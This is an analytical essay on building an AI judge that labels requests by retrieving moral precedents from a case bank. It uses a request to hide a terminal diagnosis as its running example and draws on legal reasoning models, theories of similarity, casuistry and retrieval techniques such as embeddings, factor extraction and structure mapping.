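In a common law system, each decision becomes a precedent for later ones. An AI judge could likewise fill gaps in its case bank with its own verdicts, which would make two daughters with the same request more likely to get the same label. But the judge could then retrieve a wrong verdict as precedent and repeat the mistake in similar cases.

Take a judge that counts the three nearest cases without checking whether they apply. For the daughter's request, its raw vote was 0.66 in favour of hiding the diagnosis, mainly because of the surprise party. Suppose it stores that result as "acceptable". A second, very similar request arrives, with a similarity of 0.95 to the daughter's and the same similarities as before to the human-judged cases. The three nearest cases are now the daughter's, the surprise party and the doctor:

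P(acceptable) = (0.95 + 0.84) / (0.95 + 0.84 + 0.80) ≈ 0.69

The judge stores this as "acceptable" too. When a third such request arrives, the nearest cases are the two stored decisions and the surprise party, so P is now 1. The doctor's case, the only one that really applied, is no longer among the cases retrieved, even though no person has judged anything new.

Feng and colleagues proposed, as future work, adding new queries that have no close precedent while keeping experts and the public involved as the bank grew. A developer could store the judge's decisions separately, without counting them as votes, and use them to see which kinds of request most urgently need human verdicts. People would then decide the daughter's case once, and their verdict would apply to the requests that follow.

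### Does a case bank hide its values?

Nobody can read 10,000 cases in a few minutes and object to one, as anyone can with a list of sixteen principles. *PolicyPad*, by the researchers who proposed case repositories, praises written policies as easy for people to write and understand. The values in a case bank depend on which forum supplied the seed cases, which dimensions the experts named, who voted, and how the developer combined the votes. A developer could make a bank more tolerant of deception by adding many cases about surprise parties, without changing any existing verdicts.

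But written principles also leave some of their meaning unstated, such as whether a rule against deception covers a true but evasive message. A specific case exposes disagreement about this, and people can challenge the verdict without rejecting the whole system. *PolicyCraft* automated part of this process by displaying an alert whenever a rule's treatment of a case differed from the majority vote.

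Some evidence suggests that this helps. *PolicyCraft* randomly divided the students in two university classes between the full system and a version without the case features. Over three days, the students with the full system wrote rules that won stronger support and more consensus within their own group. However, the classes were small communities with a shared purpose, and two of the researchers taught them. Students could also read most of the cases, which the public could not do with a large bank.

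Readers who inspect cases one by one can find a bad verdict, but they can't tell whether a case is missing or the collection is lopsided. For that, a developer would have to publish figures for the whole case bank, such as how many cases concern patients who asked for the truth, who voted on them, and how often the groups disagreed. Publishing the principles alongside the cases would also let readers check whether the verdicts follow them.

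## What makes two moral cases similar in the way that matters?

People look up precedents because they think similar situations call for similar verdicts. H.L.A. Hart, in *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), gives the traditional wording, "Treat like cases alike", and adds that we should treat different cases differently. But he thinks this precept is "an empty form" until someone settles which likenesses count, because any two people are alike in some respects and different in others. A court can justly ignore a murderer's hair colour but not his insanity, and the precept alone doesn't explain why.

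When a court applies a statute, the wording usually settles which differences between cases matter, because it describes the conduct the statute forbids. People who criticise the statute itself have no such text, and Hart thinks their view of which differences matter may depend on their whole moral outlook. An AI judge that labels the daughter's request is in much the same position as these critics, because the principle "do not help deceive people about serious matters" doesn't list the differences that would excuse a deception.

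A rule's purpose can sometimes narrow the dispute. If a law exists to relieve poverty, the relevant difference between two claimants is how much help each needs. If we tell patients the truth so that they can make their own decisions, it matters whether the mother has decisions to make. Someone who thought such conversations were mainly meant to spare patients distress would look at her frailty instead.

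People may also agree on a criterion without realising it. Hart observes that anyone who defended the subjection of women by claiming that they could not think rationally had admitted that the capacity for rational thought was the test. Similarly, a relative who wants to hide the diagnosis because the mother is too confused to understand it has admitted that her understanding matters. Her doctors can assess whether she is in fact that confused.

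### Why counting shared features is not enough

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that counting what two things have in common cannot show how similar they are. In a 1972 essay, later published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), he treated a property as a class of things, so that having the property means belonging to the class. In a universe of n things, any two are both members of exactly 2^(n−2) classes. If the universe contains only the daughter's request and the three cases retrieved for it earlier, every pair shares four properties, so the request has as many in common with the surprise party as with the doctor's case.

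Goodman argued that we can't settle which things are similar by dismissing most of these classes as arbitrary and counting only important properties, because importance varies with context and interests. At an airport, the pilot cares how heavy a suitcase is and its owner cares where it is going, so they will disagree about which suitcases are alike. Goodman added that once we name the relevant respect, the word "similar" adds nothing. To say that two cases are similar in that the patient asked is only to say that the patient asked in both.

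That conclusion is less damaging to a case bank than it sounds, because a judge only has to identify which respects bear on a verdict and compare cases in those respects, not measure similarity in general.

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a formula that makes both choices visible. He described each thing by a set of features and scored similarity as

s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

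Here f gives the total weight of a set of features, A ∩ B contains the features both things have, and the other two sets contain the features only one thing has. The numbers θ, α and β determine how much each set counts. Suppose we describe the daughter's request by "hiding", "family", "illness" and "asked", the surprise party by "hiding", "family" and "will be glad", and the doctor's case by "hiding", "illness", "asked" and "professional". With θ = 1, α = β = 0.5 and a weight of 1 for every feature, the request scores 0.5 with the party and 2 with the doctor. If we raise the weight of "family" to 4, the scores become 3.5 and 0.5, so the party is now the closer case.

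*Similarity* (2010), an essay on biological classification, argues that a similarity measure reflects only what its users put into it. Its example is the numerical taxonomists of the 1960s and 1970s, who hoped to sort organisms by computer without any theory of which traits mattered. Their groupings changed with the components they chose, and they had to pick an arbitrary cutoff for group membership. Bacteriologists tended to use 70% similarity, while other biologists used anything from 90 to 99%. An embedding distance also gives some features more influence than others, but nobody has chosen those features for their moral importance.

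### Comparing a case with a paradigm

One way to choose the relevant features is to start from cases whose verdict hardly anyone disputes. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended this method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Casuistry is moral reasoning from cases. Catholic theologians practised it most intensively between about 1550 and 1650, and Pascal's attacks then helped make the word an insult. Jonsen and Toulmin had both worked with a US commission on medical research ethics in the 1970s and noticed that its members often agreed on particular cases while giving different reasons, much as Sunstein later described in law.

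A casuist calls the undisputed cases paradigms. Each paradigm creates a presumption about other cases of its kind. The casuist then arranges further cases around each paradigm, gradually changing circumstances such as who acted, towards whom, and why. On this account, two cases are similar in the way that matters if they fall under the same paradigm and no difference in their circumstances is serious enough to defeat the presumption.

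In Jonsen and Toulmin's history of lending at interest, theologians began by condemning a lender who charged a poor neighbour for a loan he needed to live on. As trade grew, they came to see that a loan to a merchant who expected to profit from it lacked the circumstances that had made the original loan wrong. They could approve of the loan to the merchant while still condemning the loan to the neighbour.

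Thomas Aquinas distinguished lies told to harm someone, lies told to help and lies told in fun, and a casuist can easily place the surprise party in the third group. A casuist would not use the party to judge the daughter's message, however many words the two descriptions shared. A better starting point is the doctor who lies to a patient who has asked, which is a plausible paradigm of wrongful concealment. The daughter does not have the doctor's professional duty, but a patient's claim to information about her own body does not seem to depend on that duty, so the presumption in favour of telling her probably still holds.

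The mother's frailty is more difficult because it suggests a rival paradigm, the relative who spares a dying person needless distress. Jonsen and Toulmin recognised that hard cases often fit a paradigm ambiguously, or fit two paradigms with opposite verdicts, and that the casuist must then rely on practical judgement. Experienced doctors on an ethics committee may have that judgement. An AI judge could put the daughter's request under either paradigm and defend either choice equally fluently, so the method seems more useful for excluding the surprise party than for deciding what to do about the mother.

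### Counting factors for each side

Kevin Ashley made the comparison more exact in *Modeling Legal Argument* (1990). His program HYPO constructed arguments about trade secrets by describing each dispute as a set of factors, which are facts that tend to favour one side. The company's case was stronger if the employee had signed a confidentiality agreement, and weaker if the company had revealed its secret to outsiders.

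Precedent a is more on point than precedent b if a shares with the new case every factor that b shares, and at least one more. Formally, F(b) ∩ F(n) is a proper subset of F(a) ∩ F(n), where F(x) is the set of factors in case x and n is the new case. If each precedent shares a factor with the new case that the other does not, neither is more on point. The test does not require weighting the factors, and words like "family" count only if they favour a side.

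The table below applies this test to the three retrieved cases and to a hypothetical case from the first section, in which people condemned relatives for lying to a frail patient who had asked.

| Case | Factors for telling | Factors for hiding | Shared with the daughter's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter's request | She asked | She is frail | |
| Surprise party | None | She will soon find out, and be glad | None |
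| Doctor | Patient asked | None | Asked |
| Family of a patient who did not want to know | None | Patient did not want to know | None |
| Relatives of a frail patient | Patient asked | Patient was frail | Asked, frail |

Of the three retrieved cases, only the doctor's shares a factor with the request, and a judge could still distinguish it. In this kind of reasoning, a judge can set a precedent aside if it had a factor for the winning side that the new case lacks, or if the new case has a factor for the losing side that the precedent lacked. The mother is frail, and nothing in the record indicates that the doctor's patient was. So when the judge in the earlier example relied on the doctor's case alone and set P to 0, it assumed that asking outweighs frailty. None of the cases it retrieved settles that question, but the relatives' case does.

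Somebody still has to draw up the list of factors. Ashley could take many of his from published legal opinions. For moral cases, the nearest equivalents are the reasons people give for their verdicts and the dimensions experts name when they help build a case bank. Marking each factor only as present or absent also hides differences of degree. A patient who tires easily and one who might not survive a shock would both count as frail. HYPO allowed many of its factors to vary in degree, but its successor CATO simplified them to present or absent.

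### Comparing relations between people

A list of factors can also leave out who did what to whom. The factor "someone asked about the diagnosis" applies equally to the mother and to a curious neighbour. Structure mapping, a theory the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983, makes these roles explicit.

Gentner proposed that people understand an analogy by matching the things in one situation with those in another, such as an atom's nucleus with the sun and its electrons with the planets. They disregard attributes, such as the sun's heat and colour, and keep relations, such as one body revolving around another. If several matches are possible, they prefer one that preserves a connected system of relations, in which some relations explain others. On this account, two cases are similar if we can pair the people and things in one with those in the other so that the same connected relations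 hold in both.

We can describe the doctor's case with five relations:

- KNOWS(doctor, diagnosis)
- ABOUT(diagnosis, patient)
- ASKS(patient, doctor, diagnosis)
- HIDES(doctor, diagnosis, patient)
- PREVENTS(hiding, patient's informed choice)

If we replace the doctor with the daughter and the patient with the mother, all five relations still hold. The doctor's job is an attribute, so structure mapping ignores it. If we instead substitute the family, the guest of honour and the party, two relations fail, because the guest has not asked and the secret does not stop her from making an important choice. Structure mapping therefore pairs the daughter's request with the doctor's case even if the two descriptions share few words.

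Now suppose the neighbour asks the daughter what the tests showed, and the daughter won't say. If we put the neighbour in the patient's place, four of the five relations match: the daughter knows the diagnosis, the neighbour asks about it, the daughter hides it, and the neighbour can't make an informed choice about whatever she meant to do with the news. The fifth doesn't match, because the diagnosis isn't about the person who asked, and that difference makes hiding it acceptable. Gentner's theory explains which comparisons people find apt, but she did not design it to identify the relation that a moral verdict depends on.

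Frailty causes the opposite problem, because a strict reading of the theory would discard it as an attribute of one person, even though relatives who favour hiding the diagnosis may consider it decisive. We could keep it by restating it as a relation, for example that telling the mother would harm her. This also replaces a vague description with a claim that somebody can check.

### Treating precedents as a ranking of reasons

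Once a judge has found the right comparison, it still needs a way to weigh the reasons on both sides. Lamond's *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) argues that a legal precedent decides the balance of reasons in one case rather than creating a rule, and that later courts have to treat that decision as correct. John Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) describes courts as building a shared ranking of reasons in this way, case by case. Legal theorists call this account the reason model.

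*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines a precedent as a set of factors, an outcome, and a reason X. The reason contains one or more factors favouring the outcome that the judge considered sufficient to outweigh the set of all opposing factors, Y. The precedent therefore gives X priority over Y, written Y < X. This ranking still holds if more factors for the winning side are added to X or some are removed from Y, since neither change could help the losing side. A judge may decide a new case either way as long as the decision does not contradict the rankings already established.

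Take the relatives who lied to a frail patient. The factors were that she asked and that she was frail, and people decided that the relatives should have told her because she asked. The ranking is

{frail} < {asked}

The daughter's request has the same two factors, so the precedent settles it in favour of telling.

Suppose the mother is also about to sell her house to pay for a treatment that can't help her, so her decisions depend on the diagnosis. Only her frailty could justify hiding it, so a decision to hide it would establish {asked, decisions depend on it} < {frail}. But in the precedent, asking already outranks frailty, which means asking together with another reason for telling must outrank it too. The judge therefore has to decide for telling, even though nobody has considered a case with these three factors.

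Suppose instead that the mother earlier refused to hear the results, and has now asked for them. The judge could reach a decision in several ways:

| Decision | Reason | Ranking it would establish | Consistent with the precedent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | She is frail | {asked} < {frail} | No |
| Hide | She earlier refused | {asked} < {refused} | Yes |
| Hide | She is frail and earlier refused | {asked} < {frail, refused} | Yes |
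| Tell | She asked | {frail, refused} < {asked} | Yes |

The precedent only partly settles the case. A judge may hide the diagnosis because of the earlier refusal, or may decide that asking now overrides that refusal. But the precedent rules out hiding the diagnosis because of her frailty alone.

Caputo writes that values play a greater role in adjudication when a new case differs importantly from precedent. Under the reason model, a difference is important if it leaves both outcomes consistent with the ranking. It makes sense for an AI judge to send such open cases to people, whose verdicts would add new rankings to the bank.

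Horty proved that this model is equivalent to one in which courts follow rules but can modify them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz set two conditions on such changes. A later court may only narrow the rule, and the narrowed rule must still produce the original outcome in every case that relied on it. The rule "tell a patient who asks" could therefore gain the exception "unless she earlier refused", but not "unless she is frail", because the second exception would reverse the verdict on the relatives.

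### What if people record only a verdict?

When a case bank contains no reasons, a judge can still apply a more cautious version called the result model. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* treats this as the special case in which the reason includes every factor for the winning side. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) counts a precedent as relevant if the new case contains every factor that favoured the precedent's outcome and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked, so the new case must be at least as strong for the winning side as the old one was.

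The example in *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* consists of two abstract cases, which we can turn into stories about patients:

| Patient | Factors for telling | Factors for hiding | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A widow | She asked; her decisions depend on it | She is frail; she earlier refused | Tell | She asked |
| A grandfather | He will find out anyway | He is frail; he earlier refused | Hide | He refused |

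These two cases are compatible in the reason model, though a simple vote would count them as one verdict for each side. The widow's case establishes {frail, refused} < {asked}, and the grandfather's establishes {will find out anyway} < {refused}. The grandfather never asked, so his case has no bearing on cases where the patient did.

Under the reason model, the widow's case also settles the question that the relatives' case left open. If the mother is frail and once refused to hear the results but has now asked for them, the reason model requires telling her. The result model doesn't, because the widow's decisions depended on the diagnosis, which was an additional factor in favour of telling her. Without a recorded reason, a judge can't know whether people would have reached the same verdict if the widow's decisions hadn't depended on the diagnosis.

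So recorded reasons allow a case bank of the same size to settle more cases, but they have to be worded accurately. If a later judge took the widow's reason to be "she asked, and her decisions depended on it", the mother's case would no longer be settled. People may also agree on the verdict for different reasons, as in Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements. The developer would then not be entitled to pick one of their reasons and rank it above frailty, so the result model would be safer.

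People may also contradict each other. If former patients rank asking above frailty and carers rank frailty above asking, a bank that combines their verdicts has no consistent ranking. *When Precedents Clash* separates whether a precedent is relevant from whether it binds, by recording which court decided each case and when. For example, a relevant decision from the same day cannot bind a court, because that court could not yet have read the reasons. A developer could likewise attach a group and a date to every verdict and build a separate ranking for each group. Horty also suggests a more general version of the model that does not require the precedents to be consistent.

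### Dancy's objection

In all of these examples, asking has favoured telling and frailty has favoured hiding. Jonathan Dancy doubts that moral considerations are so regular. He is a particularist, which means he thinks that sound moral judgement does not depend on a supply of general principles. His argument, which he developed in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), bears on moral similarity as follows:

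1. A feature that is a reason for something in one situation can be no reason at all, or a reason against it, in another.
2. Moral reasons work in the same way as other reasons.
3. A fixed weighting gives each feature the same direction and strength wherever it occurs.
4. Therefore no fixed weighting of features can measure how similar moral cases are.

Dancy uses examples from outside ethics to show that the same feature can support different conclusions in different cases. If something looks red, this is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. The drug changes which conclusion the appearance supports, rather than adding a stronger reason that outweighs it.

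Whether moral reasons behave like this is more controversial. Dancy argues that borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to her, but if it turns out that she stole it from a library, the borrower has no reason at all to give it back. A critic could reply that a few moral features, such as cruelty, always count against an act. Dancy allows that some features may be constant in this way, but he attributes this to the nature of those particular features and thinks moral reasons in general need not be constant.

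Frailty can also change from a reason to hide bad news into a reason to tell it. Suppose the mother has not asked anything, but she looks after a disabled son and has made no arrangements for his care. Her frailty means she has little time left to make them. It still makes the news harder to bear, but it may now be mainly a reason to tell her soon. If a developer gives frailty a fixed weight in favour of hiding the news, the judge will still count it as a reason not to tell her.

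The reason model has no numerical weights, so it is not a fixed weighting in the full sense. But it can still give the wrong answer, because it assumes that each factor always favours the same side. Suppose the bank contains the case of a frail man with a small decision to make about his savings. People approved of hiding his diagnosis because he was frail, which establishes {decisions depend on it} < {frail}. The case of the mother with the disabled son has the same two factors, so the reason model requires hiding the diagnosis from her too, even though her frailty makes her decision more urgent.

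### Replies to the particularist

The simplest reply is to describe the factors more carefully. "Frail" combines the risk that the shock could harm the mother, which favours hiding, with her lack of time to do what she needs to do, which favours telling. The man could sort out his savings in an afternoon, so only the risk of shock was present in his case. The mother's case has an additional factor for telling, so the judge can distinguish it from his.

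Dancy could answer that the new factors may also change direction, and that we may never reach ones that don't. He also separates a reason from the conditions that allow it to be a reason. For example, the borrower may have a reason to return the book only if the lender owned it, even though the ownership isn't part of that reason. In practice, more detailed factors also mean that fewer precedents will match a new case closely enough to settle it.

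Horty offers another reply. He accepts that reasons depend on context but denies that this rules out general principles. He represents reasons as default rules, which support a conclusion unless something defeats them. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses this framework and explains that the priorities among default rules can be fixed across contexts or variable. When they are variable, further reasons determine which rule ranks higher, so the ranking can change with the circumstances.

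For example, one default rule could favour hiding the diagnosis from a frail patient, and another could favour telling a patient whose decisions depend on it. Further rules could give priority to telling if the decision is urgent, and to hiding if it is minor and can wait. The mother with the disabled son and the man with the savings then get different verdicts from the same rules. Changing the priorities doesn't reverse the direction of a reason, but a theory can handle reversals by adding one rule that cancels the original reason and another that supports the opposite conclusion. In the drug example, knowing about the drug cancels the inference from "looks red" to "is red", and a separate rule supports "is blue".

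Horty's framework shows that Dancy's argument works against fixed weights but not against reasoning from precedents in general. The remaining dispute is whether anyone could write down all the rules that adjust the priorities, since Dancy would expect new situations to keep requiring more. Even so, he thinks experience of other cases can show us how a feature might matter, so a particularist could accept a judge that reads precedents as examples but would object to one that had to follow them.

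A developer may not need to resolve this dispute, because a feature in a case bank only needs to push verdicts in the same direction across the cases that the judge compares. The developer can test this by asking people to judge four versions of the daughter's request, in which the mother is frail or robust and does or does not have a disabled son to provide for. Suppose that without the son, 45% of people accept hiding the diagnosis from a frail mother and 20% from a robust one, while with the son the figures are 5% and 15%. Frailty would then make hiding more acceptable without the son but less acceptable with him, and the developer should replace it with separate factors for the risk of shock and the lack of time. If frailty made hiding more acceptable in both settings, the developer could keep it as a single factor until some other circumstance reversed its effect.

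## How can a retrieval system measure that similarity?

A developer who knows that the mother's question matters still needs a search that takes it into account. Lawyers can use indexes that file past cases by jurisdiction, circumstances and type of evidence. Chen and Zhang point out that online comments, requests for advice and AI responses have no such index. They used the distance between embeddings as a substitute for relevance, and thought that a general-purpose embedding model would often be good enough. This substitute has a weakness for moral cases, and most of the remedies come from law or from early programs for practical ethics.

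### What embedding distance captures

An embedding model splits a text into words or parts of words, computes a list of numbers for each one based on the surrounding text, and combines these lists into one for the whole text, called an embedding. Developers usually train such models on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, so texts on the same subject end up with embeddings that are close together. Chen and colleagues at Meta compared embeddings by the straight-line distance d between them rather than by the cosine of the angle θ between them. If every embedding has length 1, then d² = 2 − 2 cos θ, and the two measures rank cases in the same order.

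Consider two requests that differ only in whether the mother asked, and a short version of the doctor's case:

- **Asked:** "My frail mother has asked what her tests showed. Write a message hiding the terminal diagnosis."
- **Not asked:** "My frail mother has not asked what her tests showed. Write a message hiding the terminal diagnosis."
- **Doctor:** "A patient asked his doctor for the results, and the doctor lied."

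A crude embedding just counts how often each word occurs. The first request has 16 different words and the second has the same 16 plus "not", so their cosine is 16 / √(16 × 17), or 0.97. The cosine between the first request and the doctor's case is only 0.25, and most of that comes from "a" and "the". The doctor's case is almost as close to the second request, at 0.24, because "not asked" still contains "asked".

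Modern embedding models do much better than this. They can give similar numbers to phrases that mean nearly the same thing, such as "results" and "what her tests showed", and "not" changes the numbers they compute for the words around it. But one list of numbers still has to represent the illness, the family, the tone and the request for a message, as well as the mother's question. Ordinary training doesn't teach the model to give the question more weight than the rest, so the two requests will probably stay closer to each other than either is to the doctor's case.

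Longer texts make this worse. In *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law*, Vishnuprabha, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) note that an embedding has the same number of dimensions whether it represents 1,000 words of facts or a 20,000-word judgment, so it loses information about the longer text. The embedding of a long conversation could likewise lose the mother's question if the daughter mentions it only once.

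How much harm this does depends on how the system uses the retrieved case. Suppose the bank contains the second request with the verdict "acceptable". If the system copies the nearest case's verdict, the first request gets the wrong label. A judge that reads both texts could instead distinguish the stored case, because the two differ only in the fact that matters.

### Rewriting cases before embedding them

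One remedy is to have a language model reduce each case to its morally relevant facts and embed the result. It would do this once for every stored case, and again for each new request. The three texts might become:

- **Asked:** "Patient asked for diagnosis. Relative hides diagnosis."
- **Not asked:** "Patient silent about diagnosis. Relative hides diagnosis."
- **Doctor:** "Patient asked for diagnosis. Doctor hides diagnosis."

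The doctor's case is now the closer of the two under the same word-counting embedding. But this depends on the model's wording. If the model had described the second request as "Patient has not asked for diagnosis", that request would again have been slightly closer.

| Compared with the first request | Original texts | Rewritten, "silent about" | Rewritten, "has not asked for" |
|---|---|---|---|
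| Same request, mother has not asked | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Doctor's case | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

So a rewriting model needs neutral wording and a fixed vocabulary in which opposite facts have clearly different descriptions. If the model writes that the doctor "lied" but that the daughter "spares her mother distress", it has partly decided the case before the search begins.

Vishnuprabha and colleagues argue that lawyers look for cases that raise the same legal issue, even if the facts are entirely different. In their system, a language model generates legal questions from a description of the facts, and the system then searches model-written summaries of past judgments that follow a fixed template. The daughter's request might become "May a relative hide a diagnosis from a patient who has asked for it?", which is very close to the question in the doctor's case.

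Their system scored 0.36 on mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant cases appear nearer the top of the results. Their comparison with a previous best of 0.1573 isn't fair, because that score comes from a different year's competition and theirs comes from 15 queries and only 50 of the dataset's roughly 2,800 judgments. They chose about 35 of the 50 for being relevant to one of the queries. If two of 50 judgments are relevant to a query, ranking all 50 at random already scores about 0.11 on average. The result suggests that searching by issue can work, but doesn't show that it works better than searching by facts.

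Questions also depend on which issue the model identifies. "May a relative spare a frail woman distressing news?" is an equally natural question about the daughter's request, but it would retrieve different cases. To avoid relying on a single framing, a developer could have the model write several questions, search with each, and combine the results.

### Matching on extracted factors

A stricter version of this remedy replaces the summary with a form. For each case, a language model records facts such as whether the patient asked for the truth, asked not to know, or did neither; whether she is frail; and whether her decisions depend on the diagnosis. The search can compare these entries directly, for example with the test for which precedent is more on point. "Asked" and "did not ask" become different values in the same field, so it no longer matters how similar the sentences look.

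In *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Ho, Colby and Fisher combine factors with embeddings. Their prototype finds precedents on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without the copyright holder's permission. The statute names four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market. A language model extracts the paragraphs that discuss each factor from every court opinion, and the system embeds those paragraphs separately. Two disputes over unauthorised use of a film may look alike overall but differ sharply in the purpose of the use if one of the uses is a parody.

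A developer could use the same approach to embed what the patient wanted to know separately from her illness, so that long descriptions of hospitals would no longer outweigh the mother's question. But Ho and colleagues took their four factors from the statute, and judges usually discuss them in order, which makes the right paragraphs easier to find. A daughter who writes for help doesn't provide a list of factors or discuss them in a set order.

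The form also needs a "not stated" option. If the daughter doesn't mention whether her mother has asked, a model that records "did not ask" adds an unsupported fact that favours hiding the diagnosis.

Even small extraction errors add up. If the model fills in each field correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all six fields of a form right only 0.95⁶, or 74%, of the time. If the stored case's form is equally unreliable, both forms will be correct only 54% of the time. People can check the stored cases in advance, as Ho and colleagues did by comparing the extracted paragraphs with the original opinions. Nobody can check the form for every response during training, so a developer would have to measure the error rate on those forms from a sample.

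Ho and colleagues then rank each document i by a weighted sum:

sᵢ = w_text · TextSimᵢ + w_cit · Citationᵢ + w_court · Courtᵢ

The second and third terms measure how influential an opinion is and how senior its court is. The user sets the weights, which add up to 1. The prototype covers 209 cases, and the researchers report only preliminary testing, on 20 complaints that no court had resolved.

Copying the idea by favouring moral cases with many votes can make an irrelevant case look relevant. Suppose text similarity has a weight of 0.7 and the number of votes, scaled from 0 to 1, has a weight of 0.3. A surprise party with a similarity of 0.75 and the maximum number of votes scores 0.825, while the doctor's case, with a similarity of 0.80 and a vote score of 0.2, scores 0.62. The party ranks higher even though it is less similar to the daughter's request. It seems better to search on similarity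 alone and use the number of votes afterwards, when weighing the precedents that the judge has accepted, because more votes make a verdict more reliable but don't make the case more similar.

### A cheap search followed by a structural comparison

Comparing who did what to whom takes more computation than comparing two lists of numbers. A system with a bank of 10,000 cases would have to make 10,000 such comparisons for every label. MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), a model of human memory that Kenneth Forbus, Dedre Gentner and Keith Law published in 1995, avoids this by searching in two stages.

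The first stage counts how often each relation occurs in a case, ignoring who is involved. It multiplies the matching counts for two cases and adds up the results. The second stage uses structure mapping to compare the few best candidates with the new case.

The five relations from the doctor's case (knowing, being about, asking, hiding and preventing a choice) show why both stages are useful. Each occurs once in the daughter's request, once in the doctor's case, and once in the case of the curious neighbour who asks about the mother's diagnosis. The first stage therefore gives the doctor's case and the neighbour's case the same score of 5. It ranks the surprise party lower because that case lacks two of the relations. The second stage separates the doctor's case from the neighbour's because the neighbour is asking about someone else's diagnosis.

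Forbus's group also worked on moral decisions. They started from psychological evidence that utilitarian theories don't capture the full range of human decision making, as described in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision Making* (2011). Their program, MoralDM, compared a new dilemma with every dilemma it had already solved. Joseph Blass and Forbus later added MAC/FAC to it because comparing every case would be impractical with a large collection.

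#### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a program that compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, the kind of choice the daughter faces. Bruce McLaren wrote the program with Kevin Ashley, who had earlier built HYPO. TRUTH-TELLER does not search for cases, so it could serve only as the second stage. People enter each case as a network of actors, relationships, possible actions and reasons. The program can describe about 80 kinds of relationship, and it sorts reasons into fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm.

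In one example, a young lawyer called Victor wonders whether to tell a client that he has never handled her kind of transaction. In the other, a children's baseball coach called Terry discovers that his star player is three months too old for the league. The program works in four steps:

1. It aligns the two cases. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and Terry should follow the rules of the game. These reasons differ in detail, but both fall under fairness.
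2. It qualifies each reason by how much trust and duty the relationship involves, how serious the consequences are, and whether the reason is altruistic or principled.
3. It selects the similarities and differences that are worth arguing about.
4. It writes the comparison in English.

The program counts one reason as stronger than another if its consequences are more serious. Otherwise, a reason is stronger if it rates higher on at least one of the other qualities, such as trust or duty, and lower on none. Fairness therefore supports telling the truth more strongly in Victor's case, because a client depends on a lawyer more than rival players depend on a coach. By the same rule, a patient's right to know would probably be stronger against a doctor than against a daughter. This comparison is more useful to a judge than a single similarity score because it shows what the cases share and where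 the precedent is weaker.

To test the program, McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade, from 1 to 10, its comparisons of 20 randomly selected pairs. They mixed in two comparisons by a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor, without telling the ethicists which were which. In a second test, the ethicists graded five comparisons between Victor's case and other cases.

| Mean grade | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
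|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 20 random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| People, 2 pairs | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Program, 5 pairs involving Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's comparisons scored higher than one of the human ones on all three measures, but two human texts are too few for a firm conclusion, and they concerned different pairs of cases. Carson Strong, one of the five graders, had also proposed a procedure for comparing cases, which the researchers hoped to automate. The ethicists often questioned the program's abstract matches. For example, one doubted whether gaining professional status and making money belonged together under "producing benefit". A modern AI judge could make the same mistake by matching the surprise party and the hidden diagnosis as "protecting someone's happiness".

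McLaren and Ashley (1999) describe their later system, SIROCCO, as a tool that helps engineers and students analyse a new ethical problem by retrieving decided cases and the parts of ethics codes that earlier decisions applied. People enter the new case on a website in a restricted language, so that different users describe similar facts in similar ways. The researchers tested the first phase of the search, including how sensitive it was to small variations in a case's description.

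SIROCCO also uses information about how earlier decisions applied an abstract principle to specific facts. In a later experiment, the program predicted which principles and past cases were relevant better than a version without this information. It also outperformed a search of the cases' full text. A moral case bank could store the same kind of information by linking each reason people gave to the sentence in the case that prompted it.

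#### Using a language model for the second stage

Both programs depended on people to encode every case by hand, which would be impossible for the thousands of responses a policy produces. A language model can now compare two cases written in ordinary prose. An embedding search could first narrow 10,000 cases to 100. The model would then compare each of those with the request and keep the five most similar, so each label would need 100 comparisons. The model's instructions could follow Truth-Teller's steps: match the people in one case with those in the other, list the reasons the cases share, and identify any reason that is stronger in one of them.

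But the second stage can't recover a case that the first stage missed. In the word-counting example, the doctor's case had a cosine of only 0.25 with the daughter's request, so 100 other stories about frail mothers might rank above it and keep it out of the first stage's results. The first search therefore has to return many cases, and running it on rewritten cases as well as the original texts helps.

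### Training the retriever

A developer can also change the embedding model itself, so that cases with the same verdict for the same reasons lie close together. Each training example contains a case q, a case p that should be close to it, and a case n that should be further away. One common form of the quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

L = max(0, m − s(q, p) + s(q, n))

Here s is similarity, and m is the margin by which the right case's similarity to the request should exceed the wrong case's. Let q be the daughter's request, p the doctor's case, and n a version of the request in which the mother has asked not to be told. If the similarities to q are 0.80 for p and 0.97 for n, and m is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 − 0.80 + 0.97 = 0.27. Training adjusts the embedding model until the similarity for p is at least 0.1 higher than for n, which makes the loss zero.

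For their case repository, Feng and colleagues generated versions of a case that differ in one dimension, and these would work very well as n. If n were a story about a stolen bicycle, an ordinary embedding model would already place it far away, so training on that example would not improve the model.

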